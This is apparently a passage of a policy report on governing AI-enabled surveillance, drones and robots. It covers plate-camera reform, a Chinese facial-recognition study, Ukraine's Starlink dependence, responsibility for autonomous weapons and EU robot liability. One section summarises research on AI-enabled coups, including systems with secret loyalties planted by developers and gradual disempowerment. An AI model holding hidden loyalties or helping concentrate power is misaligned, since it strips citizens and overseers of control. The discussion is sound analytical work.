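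A warrant rule would make an officer justify a search to a judge before running it, whereas an audit finds misuse only afterward, if at all. The rule would probably deter most searches made out of curiosity, because lying to a judge is far riskier than typing "investigation" as the reason for a search. But courts mainly enforce warrant rules by excluding evidence, which doesn't help a woman whose ex-husband is an officer and looked up her car but never charged her. To prevent such searches, the software would have to require a warrant number before showing results.

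Requiring a warrant for every search would also be impractical, given the 615,000 searches of Texas's state cameras in one month. It makes more sense to require one for searches of a car's past movements, with exceptions for emergencies such as a kidnapping, but not for stolen-car alerts. A bill from Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, would require only federal agencies to get warrants, so it might not stop a local officer from running a search for them as a favor.

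### Short retention

Deleting records quickly protects people even if officers break the rules, because nobody can search deleted data. In August Flock cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven, with an option to preserve evidence for active investigations. The new default applies only to new police customers, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Missouri now requires police to delete records unrelated to an active investigation within 30 days. The ACLU's Chad Marlow recommends 48 hours, and a Wyoming bill would allow three minutes unless a plate is relevant to an investigation or a violation.

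Under a seven-day limit, the Oklahoma deputy could not have seen a month of the driver's travels, but police would lose records of crimes that victims report late. A three-minute limit is defensible, but the cameras would then only alert police to cars they are already looking for, and would lose most of their value to detectives. A week or less seems a reasonable compromise for most towns.

Short retention protects less against a persistent stalker, who can search every few days and write down the results. Departments also set their own rules for how long they keep what their officers have found. Short retention therefore works best alongside limits on who has an account. After finding misuse, the sheriff in Hall County, Georgia, cut the number of users from 124 to 24 and retention to seven days.

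### Local approval

Some cities, including Oakland and Seattle, require council approval before police acquire surveillance technology. Such laws would have forced a public debate over cameras funded by state grants, as many were in Texas. They don't guarantee a particular result. Dunwoody's council unanimously renewed its contract in April despite residents' objections, though the mayor had the city's lawyers rework it first. After Hunyar found that the city was sharing data with more than 1,800 agencies, fewer than 500 of which shared back, officials said they had drastically cut the number of agencies receiving its data.

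Council approval of a camera purchase is more useful if the council also votes on the data-sharing settings and requires the police to publish their audit logs every year. Even then, the council controls only its own town's cameras, and residents also drive past cameras run by other towns and by businesses such as hardware stores.

States can set rules for all their police departments, but the existing ones are weakly enforced. California bars police from sharing plate data across state lines, Virginia limits which crimes they can use it for, and Illinois makes outside agencies promise in writing not to use it to enforce other states' abortion or immigration laws. The University of Washington researchers cite evidence that police regularly violate all three. The San Jose officer lost his job, but prosecutors did not charge him, at least partly because California's law on unauthorized searches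 does not cover license-plate data.

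## Facial recognition and protest in China

Chinese police buy facial-recognition software from private companies, much as American police departments lease Flock's cameras. The software compares a face on camera with a database of faces. Police can use it to identify people at a protest or follow a suspect through a city, and knowing this may deter others from protesting. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) concludes that these purchases strengthen both the Chinese government and its suppliers, although its evidence is stronger for the suppliers' gains than for the government's.

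### What the economists counted

The data on unrest came from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports around the world. It lists 9,267 local protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020.

To measure police purchases, the researchers searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the names of 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial-recognition AI. They found 28,023 contracts with police and other security bodies.

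To measure the companies' output, they counted the new software that Chinese firms must register with a ministry. They trained a model to sort the products by type of customer, such as a city government or a shop. The model identified the customer type correctly only 72% of the time, so the figures for commercial software are approximate.

The economists then compared 344 prefectures, which are administrative areas that usually consist of a city and the countryside around it, quarter by quarter.

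### Why they needed the weather

A prefecture might buy more software after a protest even if the protest did not cause the purchase. For example, a building boom could give the local government money for technology and residents a grievance about their land. Beraja and colleagues compared each prefecture with itself over time and adjusted for local income, population and government revenue, but this could not rule out every hidden cause.

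Weather helps isolate the effect of unrest because it affects whether people gather but gives police no obvious reason to buy facial recognition. If unrest that depended on the weather was followed by purchases, the unrest was probably the cause. Good weather matters little when people have nothing to protest about, so the economists combined local weather with whether unrest had happened elsewhere in China on the same day. An algorithm chose the best predictors from 18 weather measures, which left the economists less room to pick measures that suited their theory.

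The method fails if weather affects purchases other than through protests, for example if a storm damages cameras that police then replace. But weather alone did not predict purchases, so this is unlikely to explain the result.

### The three findings

Unrest led police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), police contracts for AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The weather method gave a larger effect of 0.38, but that estimate depended on how a computer randomly split the data. The median over 100 splits was 0.24, so the lower figures are safer to rely on. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, peaked in the quarter after it and then faded. Police also bought more cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits had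 desk jobs.

Police purchases of AI then weakened later unrest. The economists tested this by checking whether weather that favors protest had less effect in prefectures that already had a lot of police AI. Comparing protest counts directly would have been misleading, because police who expect trouble buy more AI. One standard deviation more AI reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. This is the weakest of the three findings. It misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance in the simplest analysis, but passes once the analysis accounts for population.

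The suppliers also produced more software. Beraja and colleagues studied companies that won their first government contract from police in a prefecture with above-average unrest. Over the next two years, these companies released about ten more products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%, and about five of the ten were for commercial customers. Their output had not been growing unusually fast before the contract. They also produced 4 to 10 more products, depending on the method, than companies whose first contract in a place with similar unrest came from a different public body, such as a hospital or school, though the lowest estimate was not statistically significant.

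Police suppliers were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting. This is hard to reconcile with the study's figure that only 1% of such companies exported anything between 2014 and 2021. The first estimate gives more weight to companies with many subsidiaries, so it probably reflects a few large firms.

### The loop in an average city

These findings form a loop. A protest leads police to buy software. The contract brings the supplier money and often access to police data, and the supplier can reuse what it learns from that data in products for shops or offices. If its software improves, police can buy a better system after the next protest.

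The datasets can be very large. In August 2018, a city police department in the northeastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a facial-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people, most of the province's population. Beraja and colleagues do not follow that city further, but their averages can be used to work through the loop for a typical prefecture.

In an average quarter, a prefecture has 2.4 unrest events, and its police sign 1.7 AI contracts and buy about 2,100 cameras. When unrest rises by one standard deviation, or about 18 events, police sign about 0.7 more contracts than usual in the next quarter and buy roughly 5,500 more cameras. A company that wins its first contract after such a rise releases about ten more products over two years. When the weather later favors protest, a prefecture with an average amount of police AI would see about 17 more events than usual,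 while one with one standard deviation more AI would see about 13 more.

The prefecture would not get from 17 to 13 in one round. At the average rate, its police sign about 40 contracts in six years, so 0.7 of a contract adds very little. The loop would make a noticeable difference only over many rounds or in a place with far more unrest than average. The economists also did not test whether the suppliers' new products made police better at preventing protests, so the last step of the loop is an inference. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

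The loop strengthens the industry more clearly than it concentrates it in a few companies. Only 14% of the companies won any security contract, and the winners averaged about 26 each. But companies without contracts did not produce less software because others won them, and some may have produced more. The study covers only facial-recognition companies, so it cannot show whether the contracts drew talent or money away from other fields.

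### What the study could miss

Only a quarter of the recorded events were protests. The others were demands, such as calls for policy change, and threats, such as to boycott. Each event counts equally, whether it involved ten people or ten thousand.

The Chinese government also controls the country's media, so some unrest never makes the news. Beraja and colleagues argue that censors have generally not targeted local unrest and that their counts are close to those from Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the American government. They also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently. These checks are reassuring, but police who are better at preventing protests may also be better at keeping reporters away from those that happen.

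The count cannot include people who stayed home out of fear. The data also omit residents who give up on complaints about corrupt officials, even though surveillance gives the police this kind of power to deter people.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the software. Cameras alone had no detectable effect on unrest, while cameras and AI together cut the effect of weather on unrest by more than half. AI bought by public bodies outside the security services made no difference, so the result probably does not come from richer or better-run cities buying more technology in general. Adjusting for police hiring hardly changed the result.

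However, police did not buy facial recognition at random, even though the weather was random. Police who buy it may also detain more organizers or read more private messages, and the study has no data on either. Beraja and colleagues identified AI contracts by the company that won them, so some may have been for other equipment, and a signed contract does not prove that police used the system. The most likely explanation is that the software made an already aggressive police force more effective. The study is much weaker evidence that the software would suppress protest without such a force.

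Its contract data also ends in 2019. Facial recognition has improved since then, so its effect may now be larger, unless protesters have become better at avoiding it.

### Whether the result applies to democracies

The findings about companies probably apply outside China, since governments of all kinds can stimulate innovation by buying new technology. Beraja and colleagues draw a comparison with DARPA, the American military research agency whose funding helped create the internet.

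The findings about protest are harder to apply to other countries because the economists studied only China. An American city council can cancel a facial recognition contract, and a judge can exclude evidence, but neither would necessarily stop police from identifying people at a march. Public opinion may also differ. In a 2019 online survey, Chinese respondents were more open to facial recognition than Americans, Britons or Germans, according to *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*. However, some people living under heavy surveillance may have hesitated to criticize it, even online.

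### Exports of surveillance AI

The same four economists later studied exports of the technology from China in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025). They used company announcements and news reports to compile 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, and the United States was close behind with 215. The table shows the average number of deals per importing country.

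| Deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies made more than twice as many surveillance AI deals as weak democracies and autocracies. But China supplied about a quarter of the deals made by weak democracies and autocracies, compared with 9% of those made by mature democracies. Its exports of other advanced technologies did not show this pattern.

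Police in China bought more AI after protests, and weak democracies and autocracies were similarly more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years when they had unrest. Their imports had not been rising unusually before the unrest, and mature democracies did not follow the same pattern.

The purchases coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but this does not prove that the technology caused the decline. A government frightened by protests might both buy cameras and interfere with the courts. The economists say only that China "may be exporting its surveillance state". Their data also leave out unannounced deals. American companies might be more embarrassed than Chinese ones to announce sales to autocracies, but the results were very similar without American exports.

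The study counts deals and does not examine who controls a system after the sale. It offers evidence about governments' power over their own people, but it does not show whether Chinese suppliers can access these systems remotely, as Yutong can access its buses.

*Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI*, a summary for the Brookings Institution, proposes regulating this trade like trade in other products with global externalities, meaning effects on people outside the deal. China would have to agree, because if only democracies restricted their exports, autocracies could buy more from China, which already sells them the most.

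### What a resident can do under Chinese law

The Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, jointly issued the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025). The measures took effect on June 1, 2025.

Suppose an apartment complex installs a gate that opens only when it recognizes a resident's face. Under the measures, the operator must explain why it needs the scan, how long it will keep the data and how the scan could affect the resident. It may not trick or pressure anyone into agreeing, and it must provide another reasonable way in for residents who refuse. Residents who consent can withdraw their consent later. The data must stay on the device unless the resident separately agrees to its transfer or another law allows it.

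A resident can complain to the authorities, who must deal with the complaint promptly and report the outcome. An operator that stores the faces of 100,000 people must register with the government. These are useful protections against landlords, shops and apps, but they are looser than those in the 2023 draft. Regulators changed the draft partly to avoid restricting the technology too much, according to Baker McKenzie's *New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology* (2025).

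The resident has far less protection from a police camera on the street outside. The measures do not expressly exempt the police, but they allow facial recognition in public places when it is necessary for public security, a reason police would give for nearly any camera. Operators must post a clear sign, and nobody may install the equipment in places such as hotel rooms or public toilets. The right to refuse applies only when the operator relies on consent. Under China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, state agencies do not need consent to carry out their legal duties, and they do not have to notify people when doing so would interfere with those duties.

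Enforcement has the same weakness. Police help check whether others follow the measures, and a resident who complains about the police to the cyberspace regulator is asking one part of the government to restrain another. As with the proposed standard for humanoid robots, the measures in practice mostly limit companies.

The measures also exempt research and the training of algorithms, so they would not cover a supplier's use of people's faces to train a better product. Other Chinese privacy laws may still apply to that use. The economists could do their study because the government's procurement database lists what police bought, when and from whom. A resident could use the database to find out who supplied the cameras on their street, but the measures do not require the police to tell that resident why they bought them.

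## Military drones in Ukraine and dependence on Starlink

Many of the Ukrainian military's drones are connected to the people who fly them by Starlink, the satellite internet network of the American company SpaceX. Ukraine cannot regulate or punish SpaceX the way China's government can regulate or punish the companies that sell surveillance software to its police.

Starlink carries data to and from a terminal, much as a phone network does. It is not itself embodied AI, because it neither senses its surroundings nor picks targets. The drones do that, some with AI software. But whoever controls the network can cripple machines that depend on it, much as Yutong could in theory stop one of its buses.

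### Why drone units rely on one company

In February 2022, at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion, a cyberattack that Western officials blame on Russia disrupted the service of a satellite operator other than SpaceX. Two days after the invasion began, Mykhailo Fedorov, a Ukrainian deputy prime minister, tweeted a request for Starlink terminals to Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive. Musk replied within ten hours that the service was active. A July 2025 Reuters investigation, republished by Insurance Journal, found that Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals by April 2025, about half of them from Poland.

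A standard Starlink terminal is the size of a pizza box and can cost a few hundred dollars. Because SpaceX has so many satellites, they are harder to jam or attack than the few distant ones that armies traditionally used. In mid-2025 SpaceX had more than 7,900 satellites, while OneWeb, its nearest rival, had about 650.

A small first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers through its camera, often uses a radio link that reaches about 15 kilometers. A drone with a Starlink terminal can send video to and receive commands from an operator hundreds of kilometers away. LB.ua's *Наскільки Сили оборони України залежні від Starlink і які альтернативи є натомість* (2026) reports that units also use Starlink to connect operators with interceptor drones launched from elsewhere. A drone officer quoted in Interia's *Strach w Kijowie. Ukraińskie zdolności bojowe na łasce Muska* said that with Starlink,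 soldiers don't have to study the physics of radio. Ukraine came to depend on Starlink mainly because it was available quickly and worked better than anything else.

### The cut in coverage in 2022

Reuters reported that in late September 2022, Musk told a senior SpaceX engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, a region Ukraine was trying to retake in a counteroffensive. Three people familiar with the order said staff then deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones monitoring Russian forces lost their connection, and artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official blamed the outage for the army's failure to surround a Russian position in the town of Beryslav, which Ukraine later retook.

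SpaceX called the reporting "inaccurate" but did not identify an error. Four months earlier, Musk had written about cutting off Ukraine, "We would never do such a thing." That same month, he also wrote that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off".

Reuters could not establish why Musk gave the reported order, exactly when he gave it, or how large an area lost service. Its three anonymous sources believed he feared that Ukrainian advances would provoke a Russian nuclear attack, a fear that some senior American officials shared. Two people who were in the area described outages, one lasting several hours and the other several days. Their accounts are good evidence that the service failed, but they could not know why, so the claim that Musk ordered it rests on the three anonymous sources. That claim is credible, especially since SpaceX's denial was vague, but it is not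 proven.

The Kherson report is separate from a better-known story about Crimea. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had switched off coverage there to stop an attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to provide it. Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed. Even in Musk's version, a businessman with no public office decided whether a Ukrainian naval attack would have a connection.

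### The speed limit in 2026

In February 2026, SpaceX's control of Starlink helped Ukraine. Russian forces had been mounting Starlink terminals on attack drones, so Ukraine worked with SpaceX to block terminals that moved faster than 90 km/h and then to disconnect every device that Ukraine had not registered. Ukrainian forces retook more than 200 square kilometers in less than a week, according to The Insider's *No connection* (2026).

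On the night of October 13, a similar limit took effect in Ukraine without warning, and links began to fail above about 160 km/h. The limit affected Starshield, the military version of Starlink, to which the Pentagon had moved about 3,000 of Ukraine's terminals. Some units lost their drones, at a cost of millions of dollars, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026).

Ukraine's defense ministry said on October 24 that the service again worked above 400 km/h (The Indian Express, *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability*, 2026). On November 12, Zelensky said that "systematic speed restrictions" had returned (Cook, *Ukraine hit by new "systematic" Starshield restrictions, says Zelensky*, 2026). By November 27, the restrictions applied only over Russian-occupied territory, according to two military sources in The Kyiv Independent's *Starshield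 speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*.

Nobody has accepted responsibility for the limit. The accounts below come from TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026), The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, Geo News' *Musk's Starlink slowdown hampered Ukraine's drone operations, WSJ reports* (2026), CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*, and Republic World's *Elon Musk Ordered Ukraine's Military Starlink Network Slowdown*.

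| Source of the account | Who imposed the limit |
|---|---|
| Musk | The US military or the president, because the government controls Starshield |
| Three officials who spoke to Reuters | Someone inside the White House |
| People who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal* | Musk, who had discussed it with President Trump beforehand |
| People who spoke to CBS News | Musk |
| Pete Hegseth, defense secretary | Not the Pentagon |
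| Marco Rubio, secretary of state | Not the White House, and Ukraine has no access to Starshield |
| Trump | "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon" |
| SpaceX | Nobody, since the problem was technical |

Rubio's claim that Ukraine has no Starshield access conflicts with the Pentagon's transfer of the terminals. SpaceX's explanation is also hard to believe. Axios found that links held at 180 km/h inside the European Union but failed at 161 km/h once a terminal crossed into Ukraine, according to Volný's *Rusové dostali volno díky americkému vypínači* (2026). The limit matches the one Starlink set for civilian plans in March, so somebody may have applied it by mistake in October. A mistake is much less likely to explain a limit that later covered only occupied territory.

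The reports about Musk and about the White House could both be true if he acted on an official's request. Zelensky told the BBC that trying to find out who made the decision was like "ping-pong", UA.NEWS's *Zelenskyy said there have been positive signals from the U.S. regarding Starshield* reported. Someone changed the setting and SpaceX presumably has a record of it, so this is not a responsibility gap. Senators from both parties have asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, and an investigator who could demand SpaceX's records might settle much of the dispute.

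Ukraine has few alternatives to Starlink that it could adopt quickly. It reportedly used the Israeli company HiSKY's satellite service for one attack on a bridge to Crimea, but that service needs specialist operators. The EU's planned satellite network will not be ready before 2029.

### What the drones can do without a link

Ukraine can also reduce its dependence on Starlink by building drones that need no connection for part of the flight. Russian jamming gave it a reason to do so long before the speed limit. According to a Ukrainian ministry's account in Euromaidan Press (2026), a drone can work out its position without GPS by comparing the roads and rivers in its camera footage with stored satellite images. Near the target, its onboard computer takes over from the operator for the final approach.

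Short-range FPV drones got this kind of targeting on a large scale in 2025, and larger "middle strike" drones followed in 2026, according to Trench Art. One of these larger drones, the American-made Hornet, has a range of more than 200 kilometers. A defense source told Janes (2026) in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and that most of their strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. These claims come from a single anonymous source, but other reports also describe heavy use.

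The software is still limited. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting his unit tested was "still raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with moving vehicles. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and attack targets entirely on their own. A former American special forces soldier said in Open Forum's *Ukraine’s drones take the fight to Russia* that in advanced cases operators define only the target and general parameters, but did not estimate how common such cases are.

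The speed limit unintentionally showed how much the drones still needed Starlink. Ukrainian military sources said that some missions suffered very heavy losses and others were canceled. These sources wanted the limit lifted, so they had a reason to stress the damage, but they were also admitting a weakness to Russia. The change barely affected ground units with stationary terminals or short-range drones on radio links. By late 2026, then, onboard software could often replace the link in the last part of an attack but not for a whole long-range mission.

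### The responsibility gap

A drone that needs no link is harder to jam, but nobody can correct its course or call it back. The philosopher Andreas Matthias anticipated part of this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). His premise was that people are responsible for a machine's actions only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it. With a conventional machine, the maker defines what it does and the operator decides whether to use it that way. But a machine that learns from experience follows rules that nobody wrote and that may change during use. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot cover all the harm they do.

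Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. A court could try a human pilot for this. Sparrow thought it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had disclosed the weapon's limits, because an autonomous machine will make choices they could not predict. It would also be unfair to blame the commander, who sent the aircraft but did not order the killing. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believed that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

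His critics reply that people make many decisions before an autonomous weapon attacks. In *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), Marcus Schulzke argued that commanders share responsibility because they set the conditions in which the weapon acts. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared weapons to bridges. Society decides how often a structure may fail, and engineers are to blame if theirs fails more often. On this view, officials who buy a weapon that misidentifies people too often are responsible for the results. If the weapon meets a strict standard and still kills the wrong person, the death may be an accident that is nobody's fault.

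The disagreement is largely about how much the weapon decides. Commanders still bear some responsibility when their artillery shells land in the wrong place. Sparrow thought the comparison with artillery fails once the weapon itself chooses whom to attack.

### A strike on the wrong truck

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy a fuel truck on a road behind Russian lines. The drone loses its link 30 kilometers short of the target. Its software steers it to the truck's predicted location and misidentifies a water tanker as the truck. The drone hits the tanker and kills the civilian driver.

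Nobody knew the drone would hit this tanker, so Matthias's condition seems to fail. But the commander knew the link might drop, and somebody had decided that the drone should then attack rather than crash in an empty field. If the commander allowed this on a road that civilians also used, she is responsible for taking the risk. If she relied on test results that procurement officials had never checked, much of the blame moves to them, or to the supplier if it hid failures. Whoever cut the link could share responsibility, but only if they could have foreseen that armed drones would fly on without it.

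A responsibility gap would remain only if everyone had tested the drone honestly and set careful limits, and the software then failed in a way no reasonable test would have revealed. Even then, the death would look much like one caused by a defective shell. Sparrow's argument is therefore weak when applied to a drone with one target and a few minutes of independence. It would be much stronger for a machine told to destroy any military vehicle it found in a district over the next week, because the person who launched it would know far less about what it would attack.

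War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a commander who uses a drone carelessly might face no criminal charge. Commanders can be liable for crimes their subordinates commit, but a drone cannot commit a crime. Ukraine would still be responsible as a state for an unlawful attack by its forces, though that would not hold any individual accountable.

Evidence would be scarce too. Uber's car recorded what its software did, but an attack drone usually destroys itself and could not have sent video with the link down. The operator who launched it would be the easiest person to blame, as Vasquez was in Tempe. An army could avoid some of this by recording the software version, the permitted target area, the drone's instructions for a lost link and the name of the approving officer before each launch.

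### Soldiers who can refuse

The commander could also have refused to send the drone. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that such refusals limit what leaders can do, because even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their orders. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Coup leaders with enough capable, obedient machines would not have needed that unit.

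Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that a developer builds in, and a small group getting exclusive access to powerful AI. They propose that military AI should refuse to help with coups, that outsiders should check models for hidden loyalties, and that no single person should control these systems.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process that requires no plot. Governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on citizens' taxes, labor and military service. If machines supply more of what a government needs, it has less reason to respond to its people, even if elections continue. Drone armies would contribute to this, as would automated work and administration.

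Drone warfare still depends on people, but it moves the power to refuse from a large number of soldiers to fewer and more distant people. Ukraine plans to build 10 million drones in 2026, which takes factories, parts, technicians and operators, and the Starshield limit showed that a supplier can stop a military campaign. In 2022 Musk's order shocked some Starlink employees, according to Reuters, but the staff carried it out.

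Human refusal is also an unreliable check. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against protesters. The government replaced and later imprisoned him, and other soldiers carried out the massacre. Even a failed refusal can be valuable, because it delays a ruler and may encourage others to refuse. A machine could in principle reject unlawful orders more reliably than a frightened conscript, but whoever controls its updates could remove that safeguard.

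Cheap drones may also spread power. They have helped Ukraine resist a much larger army, and the UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

The argument about refusal is plausible as a warning, but the war in Ukraine doesn't test it. The drones there still depend on large numbers of people, and Ukraine is using them against an invader rather than its own citizens. Both papers are mainly about AI far more capable than software that steers a drone to its target. To prepare, a government could start by keeping people in charge of any armed machines it uses at home, where the danger of a coup is greatest.

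### Rules on human judgment

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the ordinary laws of war apply to them. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Ukraine is party to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires countries to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful before they adopt it.

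The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review some kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment. The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. Its flexible wording allows for differences between a missile defense system that has seconds to react and a drone that hunts trucks, but also gives the Pentagon a lot of room to decide what is appropriate.

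Countries have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they agreed on non-binding principles, including that humans must remain responsible because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. This principle contradicts Sparrow's conclusion but does not specify which human is responsible.

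At a meeting in Geneva in November 2026, the treaty's members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026.

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. Ukraine, which has as much reason as any country to want these weapons, was among those that supported or were open to a new protocol, according to LB.ua.

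The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. It pointed to an October resolution in which 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee called for negotiations. Those states could write a treaty without waiting for consensus, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997. But the United States and Russia never joined that ban, and they would probably stay out of this one.

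Any treaty would also have to define human control carefully. A rule that a person must be able to stop a drone until the last second would require a working link throughout the flight, which for many Ukrainian missions currently means Starlink. A more practical rule would let a drone finish an attack without a link only if a named commander had first set limits on the target, area and time.

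## European liability and safety rules for a robot that injures someone

A patient injured by a care robot in the European Union has a much clearer route to compensation than the family of the truck driver killed by the drone. New EU rules on defective products apply to robots supplied from December 9, 2026, and explicitly cover software and remote updates. A hypothetical accident shows how they work.

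### A fall in a care home

Marta Keller, 84, lives in a care home in Leipzig, Germany. In mid-December 2026 the home takes out a monthly subscription for a robot that lifts residents out of bed. An American company makes the robot, and a Dutch company imports it. The maker licenses a vision model from another firm to judge whether a person is secure in the robot's arms.

On the night of January 18, 2027, the maker sends an over-the-air update. It shortens the pause in which the robot checks its grip from three seconds to one, because care homes had complained that lifts took too long. The next morning the robot starts to turn before Keller is secure and drops her, breaking her hip. Jonas, a care assistant, is standing beside the robot with a stop button, but Keller is already falling when he presses it.

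(Regulators might classify a patient lift as a medical device, which has its own safety rules. The example treats it as ordinary machinery.)

Keller would be the claimant. Only individuals can claim under the new rules, so the care home could not use them to recover the cost of a broken robot or lost business. An insurer that paid for her treatment could take over that part of her claim. The table lists the others involved.

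| Party | Position under the new rules | Evidence it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Liable if the robot was defective | Update code, tests, sensor data, reports from other homes |
| Model developer | Also liable if its model made the robot defective | Training data, known error rates |
| Importer | Liable alongside a maker outside the EU | Delivery date, safety paperwork |
| Care home | Liable only under other national law | Accident report, staff training and maintenance records |
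| Jonas | Liable only under other national law | What he saw and did |

The importer gives Keller a company in Europe to sue, so she doesn't have to pursue the maker in the United States.

### What Keller has to prove

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes companies liable for damage caused by defective products even if no one was careless. Keller must prove that she suffered damage, that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

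The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud. The robot would be a product anyway, so the main effect for Keller is that she can also sue the model developer. If the maker had used a free open-source model from volunteers, the volunteers would be exempt and the maker would be liable for the model's defects.

The outcome would be less clear if one of the maker's employees had been moving the robot's arms remotely, as 1X's staff can with NEO. The directive covers digital services that a product needs for one of its functions, but not services in general. A court would have to decide whether an employee's remote control through a headset counts as part of the robot. If not, Keller could still try to prove that the employee was negligent.

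### The maker's responsibility for updates

A product normally leaves its manufacturer's control when the manufacturer supplies it, but under the directive a robot stays within that control for as long as the manufacturer can send it updates. The manufacturer is liable for a defect that an update introduces. It can also be liable for failing to supply an update the robot needed to stay safe, but not if it supplied the update and the owner didn't install it. Release notes warning staff to hold residents more firmly would not make an otherwise defective update safe.

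The same principle covers machines that keep learning. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm this behavior causes. For compensation, this largely avoids Matthias's responsibility gap, because Keller doesn't need to find a person who could have predicted the fall. It does not answer Matthias's moral question of whether anyone deserves blame.

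### Getting the evidence

Keller does not have the robot's data or the update's test results, but she can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once she shows that her claim is plausible. A fall on the morning after an update, with an accident report and medical records, would probably be enough. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets. It can also require the maker to compile documents that do not yet exist and to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

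Germany goes further than the directive requires. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts can also order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers, software providers and product safety authorities. Keller could therefore seek records from the model developer without suing it. Third parties may refuse to reveal their trade secrets. For the most sensitive material, such as source code, the court can appoint an independent expert and at first let only the parties' lawyers see the evidence.

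At a parliamentary hearing in April 2026, the law professor Gerhard Wagner doubted that a national legislature had the power to extend disclosure this way, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). The directive bars member states from making its rules stricter or looser, but it lists disclosure by third parties among the matters it does not regulate, so the German rule will probably survive a challenge.

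Keller would have to sue before she could get a disclosure order. Germany's consumer federation wanted claimants to have a right to see evidence before suing. Wagner saw little practical need for one, because a company that knows a court can order disclosure has a reason to show its evidence early and deter hopeless lawsuits. The federation had the better argument, because this works well only when the evidence favors the company. Otherwise, the company has every reason to wait, and Keller must decide whether to risk paying its legal costs without having seen the robot's data.

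### Presumptions that help the claimant

Even with the evidence, Keller might be unable to prove exactly what went wrong inside the software. The directive therefore requires courts to presume that the robot was defective in any of these situations:

- The maker fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to disclose.
- Keller shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
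- She shows that an obvious malfunction caused the injury during ordinary use.
- She faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect, for example because of technical complexity, and shows that a defect is likely.

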